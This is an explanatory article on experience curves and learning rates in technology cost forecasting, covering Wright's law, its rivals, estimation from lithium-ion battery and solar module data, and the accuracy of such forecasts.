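# Learning-rate forecasts of technology cost and the effect of production scale

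## What is an experience curve, and what does a learning rate measure?

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to its cumulative production, or experience, which is the number of units its makers have produced so far. Each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost falls by about the same percentage, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, a product that cost $100 per unit when its makers had built 1,000 units costs $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000.

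Planners in military procurement used the relation before the Second World War, and energy economists now use it to project the cost of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. These economists estimate the past learning rate, assume how much the world will build, and extend the line. As sales of a product grow, its factories usually grow too, its makers often pay for research, and other industries improve. The learning rate combines the effects of all these changes on cost with the effect of learning itself.

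### Wright's observation and the formula

The engineer Theodore Paul Wright published the relation in 1936 in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He was director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. By his own account, quoted in Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), he had begun studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922. His graphs plotted cost against the airplane's number in the production sequence, and the line dropped steeply and then flattened. He had little data. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, one of his series stopped short of 150 aircraft and the other short of 40. Mishina also points out that the formula had no theory behind it. It was easy to compute, and later data happened to fit it well.

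The formula is

C(x) = a × x^(−b)

where C(x) is unit cost once cumulative production has reached x, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the experience exponent. The learning rate follows from comparing the cost at 2x with the cost at x:

C(2x) / C(x) = (2x)^(−b) / x^(−b) = 2^(−b)

Both a and x cancel, so the ratio is the same at every doubling and for both cheap and expensive products. Each doubling reduces cost to 2^(−b) of its previous level, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings reduce cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level, but they require production to grow 1,024-fold.

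| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost left after 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 70% | 17% | 3% |

An error of a few points in the rate hardly shows after one doubling and matters a great deal after ten.

The older literature labels curves by the percentage of cost that remains after each doubling of output, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes the standard case from aircraft assembly: the fourth plane took 80% of the direct labour of the second, the eighth took 80% of the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% of the fiftieth. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* also calls this the "Minus One-third Curve", after its exponent. Actual learning rates vary around 20%. Mishina fitted the formula to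 Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle, where direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The fitted exponent was 0.472, which means that labour per airframe fell by 27.9% per doubling.

The exponent of an experience curve is easy to confuse with the learning rate. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives the price of solar modules as $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts. That is almost 21 doublings, so the two endpoints imply that the price fell by about 24% per doubling. The article instead calculates 19.3%, because it uses 0.31, the proportion by which price rises for each halving of capacity, in place of the exponent, 0.39. Its headline figure of 20% is better supported because it is based on an average over many published studies.

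Wright's version differed slightly from the one now in common use because it measured cost as the cumulative average, meaning the average over all aircraft built so far. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guidance, gives an example in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 cost $90 and the first 40 cost $81. The total is $1,000 for 10 units and $1,800 for 20, so units 11 to 20 cost an average of $80 each. By the same calculation, units 21 to 40 cost $72 each. The newer units cost less than the cumulative average, but both figures fall by 10% per doubling.

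"Learning curve" first referred to labour hours. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, by Henderson, recounts that the Boston Consulting Group, which he founded, chose the term "experience curve" in 1966 to describe how overall cost behaves, after finding that some semiconductor prices fell about 25% with each doubling of industry volume. Henderson held that one could measure the effect in any business. Our World in Data, by contrast, says that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, do not get exponentially cheaper as production grows.

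### Why the line is straight, and why it slows down in time

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log C = log a − b × log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 units is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Each such step to the right lowers the line by the same amount.

The straight line is an approximation, as people who worked with the curve knew early on. Colasuonno reports that Wright himself let the slope of the total cost curve change at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) mainly asked whether the line is straight. One of his arguments is purely arithmetical: if total cost is a sum of parts, it can follow a straight line only when all the parts have the same slope. Suppose that labour and materials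 each make up half the cost of the first unit, and that labour falls 20% per doubling and materials 5%. Total cost then falls 12.5% at the first doubling. After ten doublings, materials make up about 85% of the remaining cost, so the next doubling reduces the total by only about 7%.

Even where the line is perfectly straight, cost falls more slowly each year unless output grows. Suppose a factory makes 100 units every year. Its cumulative production doubles from 100 to 200 during the second year. The next doubling takes two years, then four, then eight, because each one requires as many units as the factory has already made. With a learning rate of 20%, the first 20% reduction takes one year and the fourth takes eight. A new technology has low cumulative production, so a modest rise in orders can double it several times in a few years, while the next doubling for an old technology such as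 steel may be decades away.

### Three laws with three different predictors

Wright's law is one of several simple rules for predicting how costs fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares it with two others that use a different variable to predict cost.

Moore's law was originally Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Nagy and colleagues use a generalised form, in which the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time, regardless of how much is produced. The third rule comes from Goddard, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. In *Debunking the Learning Curve* (1982), he used data on American integrated circuits to argue that cost depends on the current annual rate of production. In his account, growth in demand makes mechanisation and larger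 batch facilities possible, and without growth both are "seriously curtailed". He thought cumulative production "hides more than it reveals" because it merges annual output and time into one variable.

| Law | Predictor | Formula | Cost if annual output stays level | Cost if annual output shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time, t | B × e^(−mt) | Falls by the same percentage every year | Falls by the same percentage every year |
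| Wright | Cumulative production, x | B × x^(−b) | Falls, more slowly each year | Falls more slowly still |
| Goddard | Annual output, q | B × q^(−s) | Stays level | Rises |

Here B is a constant, and m, b and s set the speed of decline. The last two columns show how differently the laws explain why things get cheaper. In most real data, though, output grows, often roughly exponentially, and then the three laws are very hard to tell apart.

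Devendra Sahal gave the reason in 1979. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law, C = B × e^(−mt), and that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). The second equation can be solved for time: t = (1/g) × ln(x/A). Putting this into the first gives

C = B × (x/A)^(−m/g) = constant × x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with the exponent b = m/g, but the derivation includes no learning from production. Cost falls and production grows simply as functions of time, and plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes still gives a perfect experience curve.

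Suppose cost falls 10% a year regardless of how much is produced, while cumulative production grows 40% a year. Production then doubles about every two years, and an analyst will find a learning rate of about 19.5%. If production grows only 15% a year, doubling takes about five years, and the same 10% annual decline gives a learning rate of about 41%. The second rate is higher only because each doubling includes more years of falling cost.

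Goddard's law follows from the same algebra. Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009) that when output has long grown at a constant rate, cumulative output grows at that rate too. Cumulative output is then a fixed multiple of annual output. At 40% annual growth, for example, it is always three and a half times the current year's output. Any curve that fits one will therefore fit the other with the same exponent.

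Nagy and colleagues tested how closely real technologies match Sahal's conditions, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted the rate of cost decline m, the growth rate g and, separately, the Wright exponent. The exponents were close to m/g, even though some of the series were noisy and fitted an exponential poorly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, note that adding up past output to get cumulative production also damps fluctuations, so the logarithm of experience looks much like a straight line in time. As these findings would suggest, Wright's and Moore's laws forecast almost equally well in tests on past data, so a good fit to an experience curve is weak evidence that experience caused the decline.

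### Four causes inside one rate

The first cause is learning by doing, in which people learn to produce more cheaply as they gain experience. Workers get quicker at repeated tasks, and engineers hear from the shop floor which steps go wrong and redesign them. Consistent with this, Hirschmann found that the learning rate was about 20% where three-quarters of the direct labour was assembly by hand, about 15% where assembly and machine work were equal, and about 10% where three-quarters was machine work. Work paced by people thus improved faster than work paced by machines, although the two kinds of work also differ in other ways.

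Economies of scale depend on how much a plant or firm makes now, regardless of how much it made in the past. Hirschmann gives the engineers' rule that the construction cost of a process plant rises with about the 0.7 power of its capacity. Doubling the capacity then multiplies the construction cost by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, so each unit of capacity costs about 19% less. Doubling plant size alone can therefore cut construction cost per unit of capacity by nearly as much as a 20% learning rate cuts cost per doubling of experience.

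Wright never called his result a learning curve, and his explanations for it mixed these two causes. He listed workers' growing proficiency, the spreading of set-up time over more aircraft, and the use of less skilled labour as tooling and standard procedures were introduced. Mishina compares this list with Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, where ten workers made 48,000 pins a day by dividing the work, and finds that the reasons correspond almost perfectly. Smith, however, was explaining the advantage of a high rate of output. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and judges that only one is unambiguously about learning. The other two fit economies of scale equally well.

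Research is harder to classify, because some of it would go on without any sales, while some depends on them because a firm with large volumes gains more from a cheaper process. Hirschmann reports that in 1955 an oil refiner could duplicate the capacity of a 1942 catalytic cracking plant with about a third of the steel. He attributed most of that saving to better designs and less of it to builders' practice in constructing plants. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of chemical products by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, in which the products whose costs tracked production most closely also had dedicated research projects. In such a case, cumulative production would predict cost well even though research caused much of the fall in cost.

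Finally, progress arrives from outside the industry: better machine tools, cheaper computing, new materials, or improvements in a country's economic institutions. This is exogenous progress, which would have come even if nobody had made the product in question. (Nordhaus uses the term more broadly, for every source of decline other than learning, scale and research included.)

The mixture matters because the causes respond to different things. Suppose a government places one very large order and then stops buying. What workers and engineers learned while filling it can outlast the order, at least while they stay and remember it. The savings from a large plant shrink when the plant runs half empty. Research results remain, but the order may not have prompted them, and outside progress would have happened anyway. The learning rate is measured by comparing cost with cumulative production alone,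 so it could be the same 20% under any mixture of the four. When demand grows quickly, it can also overstate the effect of experience, because the scale of production grows at the same time.

### Cost and performance metrics

A technology can be tracked by its performance as well as its cost. A performance metric is a physical measure of what the technology does, such as the speed of a computer or the efficiency of a solar panel. The usual metrics for batteries are energy density, the energy stored per unit of volume in watt-hours per litre (Wh/L), and specific energy, the energy stored per unit of mass in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). A cell that stores 12 watt-hours, fills 0.02 litres and weighs 50 grams has an energy density of 600 Wh/L and a specific energy of 240 Wh/kg. Building the same cell in a factory ten times as large may make it much cheaper but does not change either figure.

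Nagy and colleagues note that no single metric covers everything a buyer cares about. Computers, for example, differ in speed, storage, size and price. They chose inflation-adjusted unit cost mainly because it allows comparison across very different products. They concede that the unit itself can change, since a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier decades.

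A performance improvement can also count as a cost reduction, depending on the unit. If the 12 watt-hour cell costs $3, its storage costs $250 per kilowatt-hour. A new chemistry that fits 15 watt-hours into the same cell at the same price lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour by 20%, to $200, while the cost per cell stays the same.

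## How is a learning rate estimated, and how much do the data sway it?

To estimate a learning rate, an analyst plots past costs against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and converts its slope into a percentage. Most of the work is in assembling the data, and the analyst's choices at that stage can change the estimated rate by ten percentage points or more.

Lithium-ion cells are a good example, because many researchers have estimated their learning rate and reached different answers. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found published rates for small cells ranging from 14% to 30%. They then re-estimated the rate from the original records.

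### From price records to a learning rate

The analyst first needs series of unit costs and output for the same product. Cost records are scarce, so most studies use prices, although prices can diverge from costs. Ziegler and Trancik found 25 series of cell prices or costs and 27 series for the number of cells sold or produced each year. From these they built one price series for all lithium-ion cells and another for cylindrical cells, the oldest shape. They averaged overlapping price sources and used the highest count where counts of all cells disagreed. According to their supplement, prices for 1992 to 1995 in one main source for cylindrical cells were 1.75 to 1.91 times those in the other.

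The next step is to remove inflation. Ziegler and Trancik converted yen to dollars at historical exchange rates and restated all prices in 2018 dollars, using the deflator for US gross domestic product, an index of the general price level. Skipping this step makes the estimated learning rate too low, especially for products whose output grows slowly. Suppose a product's inflation-adjusted cost falls 20% per doubling while general prices rise 2% a year. The unadjusted data would give a learning rate of about 17% if cumulative production doubles every two years and about 12% if it doubles every five.

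Records of output often start years after production did, so adding them up misses the earliest units. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fill the gap by assuming that output had always grown at the average rate seen in the recorded years. If output was Q in the first recorded year and grew at rate g, earlier production adds up to

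Q/(1 + g) + Q/(1 + g)² + Q/(1 + g)³ + … = Q/g

Suppose the data begin in a year when makers produced 100 units, and production had always grown 25% a year. They would have made 400 units before that year. Suppose also that production keeps growing at that rate and cost falls 8% a year for the next nine years. If the 400 earlier units are counted, cumulative production rises from 500 to about 3,725, slightly less than three doublings, and the learning rate is about 23%. If they are left out, it rises from 100 to about 3,325, or about five doublings, and the learning rate is only 14%.

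The correction can also mislead when output grows slowly, because it becomes very large. Milk production in the data of Lafond and colleagues grew by about 0.8% a year, so the formula adds about 125 years of output at the first year's level. The 78-year record then covers less than one doubling of cumulative output. The fitted exponent is 2.59, which implies a learning rate of 83%, even though the product improved by about 2% a year. Lafond and colleagues applied the correction to every product for consistency and accept that it may not be meaningful for all of them.

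Lithium-ion cells pose less of a problem because they went on sale only in 1991, but the first year still matters. The annual market, measured in energy capacity, grew by nearly six orders of magnitude after 1991 but by only about 4.7 after 1992, so it grew more than tenfold between those two years.

The analyst then takes logarithms of both series and fits a line, usually by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Writing X for the logarithm of cumulative production and Y for the logarithm of cost, with bars for averages, the experience exponent is

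b = −Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(X − X̄)²

Years at the start and end of the record, where X is far from its average, influence the result most. Finally, the formula 1 − 2^(−b) converts the exponent b into a learning rate.

For 1992 to 2016, Ziegler and Trancik estimated a learning rate of 20.4% for all cells (an exponent of about 0.33) and 24.0% for cylindrical cells, although the two prices fell at almost the same rate, by 13.1% and 13.3% a year. The learning rates differ because the market grew about 12,600-fold after 1992 for all cells and about 2,500-fold for cylindrical cells. Nearly the same fall in price was therefore spread over more doublings for all cells, so their price fell less with each doubling.

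Goodness of fit does not establish which predictor is right. Ziegler and Trancik fitted lines to the logarithm of price and reported R², the share of its variation that each line accounts for. For all cells, R² was 0.88 with cumulative production as the predictor, 0.95 with the calendar year and 0.96 with cumulative patent filings. For cylindrical cells, production fit better than the calendar year, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.91.

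### Levels or yearly changes

The regression above is called a regression in levels because it compares the level of cost with the level of experience. The usual formulas for its margin of error are valid only if each year's deviation from the line is independent of the last. But a shortage of materials or a price war can keep prices above or below the line for several years. When errors are correlated in this way, 25 annual observations contain less information than 25 independent ones, so the calculated margin of error is too narrow.

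Correlated errors can also be a sign of a spurious regression, in which two steadily drifting series fit a line closely even though neither affects the other. Lafond and colleagues checked 51 products and technologies with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error is close to the last. For about half of them, the statistic was lower than R², which is a common warning sign of a spurious regression.

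They therefore preferred a regression in yearly changes, in which the change in the logarithm of cost depends on the change in the logarithm of experience:

ΔY = −b × ΔX + η

Here η is the year's random shock. In this model shocks accumulate, so cost can drift away from the original line and never return.

Suppose cumulative production doubles every year and cost falls from $100 to $80, $64, $51.20 and $40.96, then a shortage keeps it at $40.96 for another year. A regression in levels gives a learning rate of 17.4%, and one in changes gives 16.3%. Their forecasts for the next doubling differ more. The regression in levels predicts a cost of about $30 because it implies that the effect of the shortage will disappear, while the regression in changes starts from the latest cost and predicts about $34.

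Estimating the exponent from changes can still give a spurious result, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Their equation has no constant term, so it cannot account for a decline in cost that would have happened without production. If experience also grows at a nearly steady rate, the estimated exponent is close to Sahal's ratio of the two trends, m/g, whether or not any learning occurred.

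The approach gives a more cautious margin of error. The standard error of b is the size of the typical shock divided by the square root of Σ(ΔX)², so it is smaller when the record is longer or production grows faster or more unevenly. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues have 41 years of data, an exponent of 0.38 and a typical shock of about 0.145 in the logarithm of price. With the production growth they report, the standard error is about 0.07, and a 95% range for the learning rate is roughly 16% to 30%. This range, from a single long record, is nearly as wide as the range of published rates for lithium-ion cells.

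Other analysts estimate the margin of error by simulation. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes a bootstrap, in which the analyst draws random pairs of cost and cumulative production from the data, with repeats allowed, and refits the line. Doing this many times gives a distribution of learning rates. Drawing the pairs one by one breaks up any run of related errors, so this method can also give a range that is too narrow. *Cost Reducing Adiabatic Compressed Air Energy Storage for Long Duration Energy Storage Applications* (2025) simulates measurement errors instead. The analyst varies the data points within their uncertainty over thousands of runs and checks whether the exponent stays about the same. Neither procedure accounts for the possibility that another analyst would choose a different unit or different years.

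### Units and time windows

Most earlier studies of lithium-ion cells measured cumulative production in megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy capacity. Ziegler and Trancik compared this measure with the number of cells produced. Their learning rates for 1992 to 2016 are below, with the estimated error in percentage points in brackets.

| Price series | Number of cylindrical cells | Number of all cells | Energy capacity of all cells (MWh) |
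|---|---|---|---|
| Cylindrical cells | 24.0% (1.1) | 21.7% (0.9) | 20.1% (0.9) |
| All cells | – | 20.4% (1.4) | 18.9% (1.3) |

The rates in the last column are lower because capacity grew faster than the number of cells. As the technology improved, a cell of a given size stored more energy, so the same history contains more doublings when the analyst counts megawatt-hours. Ziegler and Trancik regard the extra capacity per cell as partly a result of progress, and conclude that including it in experience leads to an underestimate of the learning rate. (Counting energy density as part of what a cell provides raises their rates further.)

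The top row also shows the effect of a mismatch in earlier work. Comparing the price of cylindrical cells with the number of all cells, rather than just cylindrical ones, lowers the learning rate from 24.0% to 21.7%.

For a forecast, using the same unit as the learning-rate estimate matters more than finding the one correct unit. The 24.0% rate, for example, was not estimated for megawatt-hours of all cells, for which the matching rate is 20.1%. If the 24.0% rate were applied to projected megawatt-hours of all cells, the predicted price after ten doublings would be about 6% of its starting level, compared with nearly 11% at the matching rate.

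The choice of years has a larger effect. Three of the earlier studies that Ziegler and Trancik list use price data ending in 2005. Mayer and colleagues started in 1991 and found a learning rate of 14%. Matteson and Williams started in 1993 and found 22%. Shinoda and colleagues, whose data probably begin in 1995, found 30%. The three studies used different price data, so the starting year may not explain the whole difference. But a very small market doubled several times in the early 1990s, so including those years spreads the fall in price over more doublings.

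To isolate the effect of the choice of years, Ziegler and Trancik used the same price series for all cells and market series in megawatt-hours throughout, and fitted a learning rate to every interval of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016, about 200 overlapping windows. The exponents averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Exponents within one standard deviation of the average correspond to learning rates of about 15% to 29%, almost the full range in the published literature. When they repeated the fits for cylindrical cells, the combined results covered nearly all previously reported rates.

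The errors of 0.9 to 1.4 points in the table measure only how closely the data fit one line over one period. A forecaster with data from a different decade could easily have got an estimate that differed by five or more points.

Longer windows of data gave more consistent learning rates, as did more recent ones. Ziegler and Trancik found no clear tendency for the average rate to rise or fall in later years, which gives little reason to think that learning in lithium-ion cells was slowing before 2016. The inconsistency across shorter windows is a reason to distrust rates fitted to a few years of data, such as several published rates for electric-vehicle battery packs that rest on only four to seven annual prices.

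### What the spread does to a forecast

To see how much the choice of data matters, Ziegler and Trancik took the lithium-ion cell price series behind the earlier studies, fitted a constant annual rate of decline to each one and extended it to 2050. The annual declines ranged from 8.8% to 29%. In the preprint of their paper (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020), cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour, which has served as a target for cheap cells, between 2009 and 2027, depending on the series. They would reach $20 between 2015 and 2042. Ziegler and Trancik used these lines to show how much the data differ and warned against relying on simple extrapolation to forecast prices.

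The early end of the range was already wrong when they published it. According to Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%*, which uses their data, cells cost $181 per kilowatt-hour in 2018, down from $7,500 in 1991. Prices reached the target later, near the late end of the range. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that the average cell price in the research firm BloombergNEF's December 2025 survey was $74 per kilowatt-hour, down 5% in a year. The comparison is rough because the survey covers all market segments, while most of the older series describe cells for consumer electronics. A 2025 dollar is also worth less than the dollars in those series, so prices adjusted for inflation reached the target somewhat earlier.

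Those extrapolations used time as the predictor. The spread in learning rates has a similar effect on forecasts of how much production is needed to reach a given price. For the price to fall from $181 to $75, cumulative production must grow about 5.5-fold at a learning rate of 30%, but about 57-fold at 14%. A government considering whether to subsidise sales until a technology becomes competitive would therefore expect very different costs under the two rates.

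### Newer data and other technologies

Our World in Data's long-run estimate for lithium-ion cells is 18.9% per doubling, the same as the all-cell figure in the last column of the table. It uses data that end in 2016. Our World in Data's *Price of lithium-ion battery cells* now has a series for 1991 to 2024, which Rupert Way compiled from Ziegler and Trancik's data and from figures by BloombergNEF and the consultancy Avicenne Energy. Way's compilation also covers production, so analysts can repeat the regression with eight more years of data.

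Studies of electricity technologies disagree at least as much. *A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* (Rubin, Azevedo and colleagues, 2015) compiles published learning rates for 11 technologies. The rates based on cumulative production alone ranged from 10% to 47% for solar panels and from −11% to 32% for onshore wind. A negative rate means cost rose as capacity grew. The review is more than a decade old, so it is best used as a record of how widely estimates have varied. For solar modules, Our World in Data gives a newer figure of 20.2%, well inside the old range.

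Some of the variation between technologies would remain even if everyone used the same method. Lafond and colleagues applied one procedure to all 51 products they studied. Even among those whose output grew by more than 20% a year, the exponents ranged from 0.07 for wind turbines (a learning rate of about 5%) to 0.91 for hard disk drives (about 47%).

This makes it risky to borrow a learning rate from another product, but for a new technology there may be little else to go on. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, notes that the rate for a nascent technology either cannot be determined from data or is highly uncertain. Different components may also get cheaper through different mechanisms. A forecaster then has to choose both a rate and a model structure before there is a record to check them against.

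## How is a learning rate turned into a cost forecast, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

An experience curve relates a product's cost to its cumulative production. An analyst can use it to forecast that cost will be 20% lower after the next doubling of cumulative production. To forecast the cost in 2030, the analyst also has to forecast cumulative production by then. Even if the learning rate is right, the 2030 forecast will be wrong if production grows faster or slower than expected.

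### From a learning rate to a price in a given year

Solar modules can serve as a worked example. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* The estimates of Lafond and colleagues supply the rest: an exponent of 0.38, which is a learning rate of 23%, and cumulative production that had grown by 0.318 a year in natural logarithms, or about 37%. If production keeps growing at that pace, the price in 2030 follows in three steps:

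1. In 17 years, cumulative production grows by a factor of e^(0.318 × 17), or about 223.
2. A 223-fold increase is about 7.8 doublings.
3. Each doubling leaves 2^(−0.38), or 76.8%, of the price, so modules cost $0.82 × 0.768^7.8, or about 11 cents per watt in 2013 dollars.

The same calculation gives a price of 40 cents for 2019, close to Our World in Data's figure of 38 cents. However, the two sources adjust for inflation separately, and one close match is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

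The table repeats the calculation for 2030 with slower growth and with learning rates of 16% and 30%, the ends of the 95% range calculated earlier for solar modules. Prices are in cents per watt.

| Annual growth of cumulative production | Total growth by 2030 | Learning rate 16% | Learning rate 23% | Learning rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11-fold | 45 | 33 | 24 |
| 25% | 44-fold | 32 | 19 | 12 |
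| 37% | 223-fold | 21 | 11 | 5 |

Reducing growth from 37% to 15% a year triples the forecast price, while reducing the learning rate from 23% to 16% doubles it. In *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, Alberth cites a 2004 comparison by Schaeffer in which learning-curve projections for solar panels missed partly because they assumed that the latest growth rates, some as high as 50% a year, would continue, which they did not.

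Constant growth is only a convenient assumption. Production of a successful technology tends to follow an S-curve, growing roughly exponentially for decades and then levelling off as the market fills up. If cost follows cumulative production, it also falls more slowly once production levels off. Many energy models try to calculate growth in a loop, using cost to estimate how much people will install and then using those installations to estimate the next cost. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) warn in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that small errors can quickly grow in such a loop. They instead specify a deployment path and forecast only the cost that would go with it.

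### How wide the error band should be

A single figure such as 11 cents gives no idea of how far off it might be. Lafond and colleagues derive a whole distribution of future costs from the regression in yearly changes described earlier:

ΔY = −b × ΔX + η

Y and X are again the natural logarithms of cost and cumulative production, and the random shock η comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The analyst does not know b and has to estimate it from m past yearly changes, ΔX and ΔY, by fitting a line through the origin:

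b̂ = −Σ(ΔX × ΔY) / Σ(ΔX)² = b − Σ(ΔX × η) / Σ(ΔX)²

The right-hand side shows how past shocks distort the estimate. If prices happened to fall in years when production grew quickly, b̂ is too high.

The forecast starts from the latest cost, Y(T). Let F be the assumed increase in X over the next τ years. The forecast is

Ŷ(T+τ) = Y(T) − b̂ × F

and its error, actual minus forecast, is

(b̂ − b) × F + η(T+1) + η(T+2) + … + η(T+τ)

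One part of the error comes from using the wrong exponent and the other from shocks that have yet to happen. The two are independent, so their variances add up:

expected squared error = σ² × [τ + F² / Σ(ΔX)²]

If production grows at the same constant rate before and after the forecast date, the growth rate cancels, and the formula becomes

expected squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The typical error from future shocks grows with the square root of the horizon, because good and bad years partly offset each other. An error in the exponent repeats every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. If the exponent is estimated from 40 yearly changes, its error contributes a fifth of the variance of the forecast error ten years ahead and half 40 years ahead. With only five yearly changes, it contributes half after five years.

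Shocks also tend to persist from one year to the next. To allow for this, Lafond and colleagues let each year's shock include a fraction ρ of the previous year's new disturbance. They use 0.19, an average across technologies, for all of them because most price series are too short to estimate ρ for each technology. At long horizons with plenty of data, this persistence multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²), or 1.37.

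For solar modules, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. Applied to the example above, with growth of 37% a year, the method gives these results:

| Year | Years ahead | Central forecast, cents per watt | 95% range, cents per watt | Share of variance from the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 45 | 20 to 99 | 11% |
| 2023 | 10 | 24 | 8 to 79 | 20% |
| 2030 | 17 | 11 | 2 to 54 | 30% |

The upper end of the range for 2030 is about 26 times the lower end, even though the forecast uses one of the longest records available. This range assumes that the analyst knows future production exactly. A forecast for a specific date needs a wider range, because production could turn out differently.

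The term F² / Σ(ΔX)² matters when demand surges. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows twice as fast as it did in the past, F doubles and the exponent's contribution to the variance quadruples. In a forecast ten years ahead, the exponent would then contribute as much variance as all the future shocks combined.

### Tests on past data

Analysts usually test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means fitting the model only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Alberth did this with a small, mixed set of technologies, including solar modules, power plants, memory chips, plastics and the Ford Model T. Nagy and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond, and Lafond and colleagues used larger samples, which overlap heavily because most of the data come from the same database.

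| Test | Technologies | Data behind each forecast | Horizon | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberth | 12 | All earlier points, at least two | 1 to 6 doublings | Cumulative production |
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | All earlier years | As far as each series allows | Time, annual output, cumulative production and combinations |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | Latest six years | 1 to 20 years | Time |
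| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Latest six years | 1 to 20 years | Cumulative production, compared with time |

Nagy and colleagues measured the error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They found that the square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast horizon, which they describe as 2.5% per year. This figure applies to the square root, so it doesn't mean that a price forecast drifts off by 2.5% a year. If the square root is 0.20 at some horizon, it will be 0.45 ten years further out, and the error itself will have grown fivefold, from 0.04 to about 0.20.

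In the data of Nagy and colleagues, some technologies were much easier to forecast than others, and these differences were about ten times as large as those between the competing laws. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. On their fitted line, the typical yearly shock is about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year.

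Farmer and Lafond also used 6,391 forecasts to test whether the error bands were wide enough. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But when they treated shocks as independent from year to year, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the actual ones. To match the errors, they had to set the persistence parameter to 0.63, although estimates from the individual series were about 0.25. Lafond and colleagues found a similar discrepancy. Matching their forecast errors required a value of about 0.4, but they kept the simple average of 0.19 because the higher value changed with the length of the data window and the horizon.

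This choice strongly affects the estimated risk of a bad outcome. Using 0.63, Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% probability that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Under the assumptions behind the table above, the probability is below 1%, partly because prices fall faster and partly because shocks are less persistent. The higher persistence figure is better for worst-case planning because it matched the errors forecasters would have made.

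Some evidence suggests that technologies improved slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this. Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, about as much as one would expect if the underlying trends were stable. This supports using the whole record rather than only the latest years.

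Alberth tested a compromise that keeps the old data but gives recent years more weight. This improved forecasts for Brazilian ethanol, whose price began to fall faster as experience grew, but worsened those for gas-fired power plants. Across all 12 technologies, it tended to reduce the average error but increase the spread, so the evidence does not clearly favour either approach.

All these samples leave out most failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Alberth notes that every technology in the sample had achieved some success. The tests therefore show how well one can forecast a technology that keeps improving, and they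 understate the risk for a new technology that may not.

### Small errors in logarithms can be large errors in money

Alberth's forecasts were close to unbiased in logarithms. Their errors were roughly symmetrical after one doubling, which typically took two to six years, and still reasonably so after three. Only four technologies had enough data to check the forecasts after six doublings, and their actual prices were on average 5% above forecast in logarithms.

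In dollar terms, however, the forecasts were too low on average, and the bias grew with the forecast horizon. This is because errors that cancel in logarithms don't cancel in dollars. Suppose two products are each forecast to cost $100, and one ends up costing $200 and the other $50. One price is double the forecast and the other is half of it, so the logarithmic errors average to zero, but the average price is $125.

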